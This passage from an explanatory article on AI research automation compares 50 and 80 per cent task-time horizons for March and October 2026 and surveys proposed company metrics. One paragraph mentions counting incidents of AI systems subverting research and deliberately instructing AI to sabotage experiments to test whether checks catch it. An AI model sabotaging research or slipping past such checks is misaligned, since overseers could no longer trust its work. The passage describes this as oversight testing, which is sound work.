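Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check over a longer period if we assume that METR's curve applies and treat the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

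| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon at 80 per cent success has grown little, as Naam says, but the horizon at 50 per cent has grown at close to METR's pace. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones. The 80 per cent figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below two hours, the shortest task length in these data. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The table covers only two dates, so it cannot show whether the growth of either horizon has sped up.

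### What companies could measure

Benchmarks omit most of this, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track the research process directly. One of their metrics is the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on things like computing rather than on people. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers, but it would also rise if a company ran larger experiments. Separate figures for spending on AI researchers and on experiments would help fill a gap in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who did not know how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers.

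Another metric is how researchers divide their time. If they stop writing code and spend their days checking agents' code, checking may be the next limit on the pace of research. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee it. They would count incidents in which an AI system subverts the research. They would also have companies instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, to find out whether the usual checks catch it. Companies would also record how many ordinary defects there were and how long each took to find, and would count serious ones separately.

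These metrics cover the causes and side effects of faster progress better than a capability score does. However, they do not combine into one number, and Chan and colleagues do not specify how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies the lack of a threshold as a problem for any such set of metrics, because a company that sees a figure rise still has to decide when to act.
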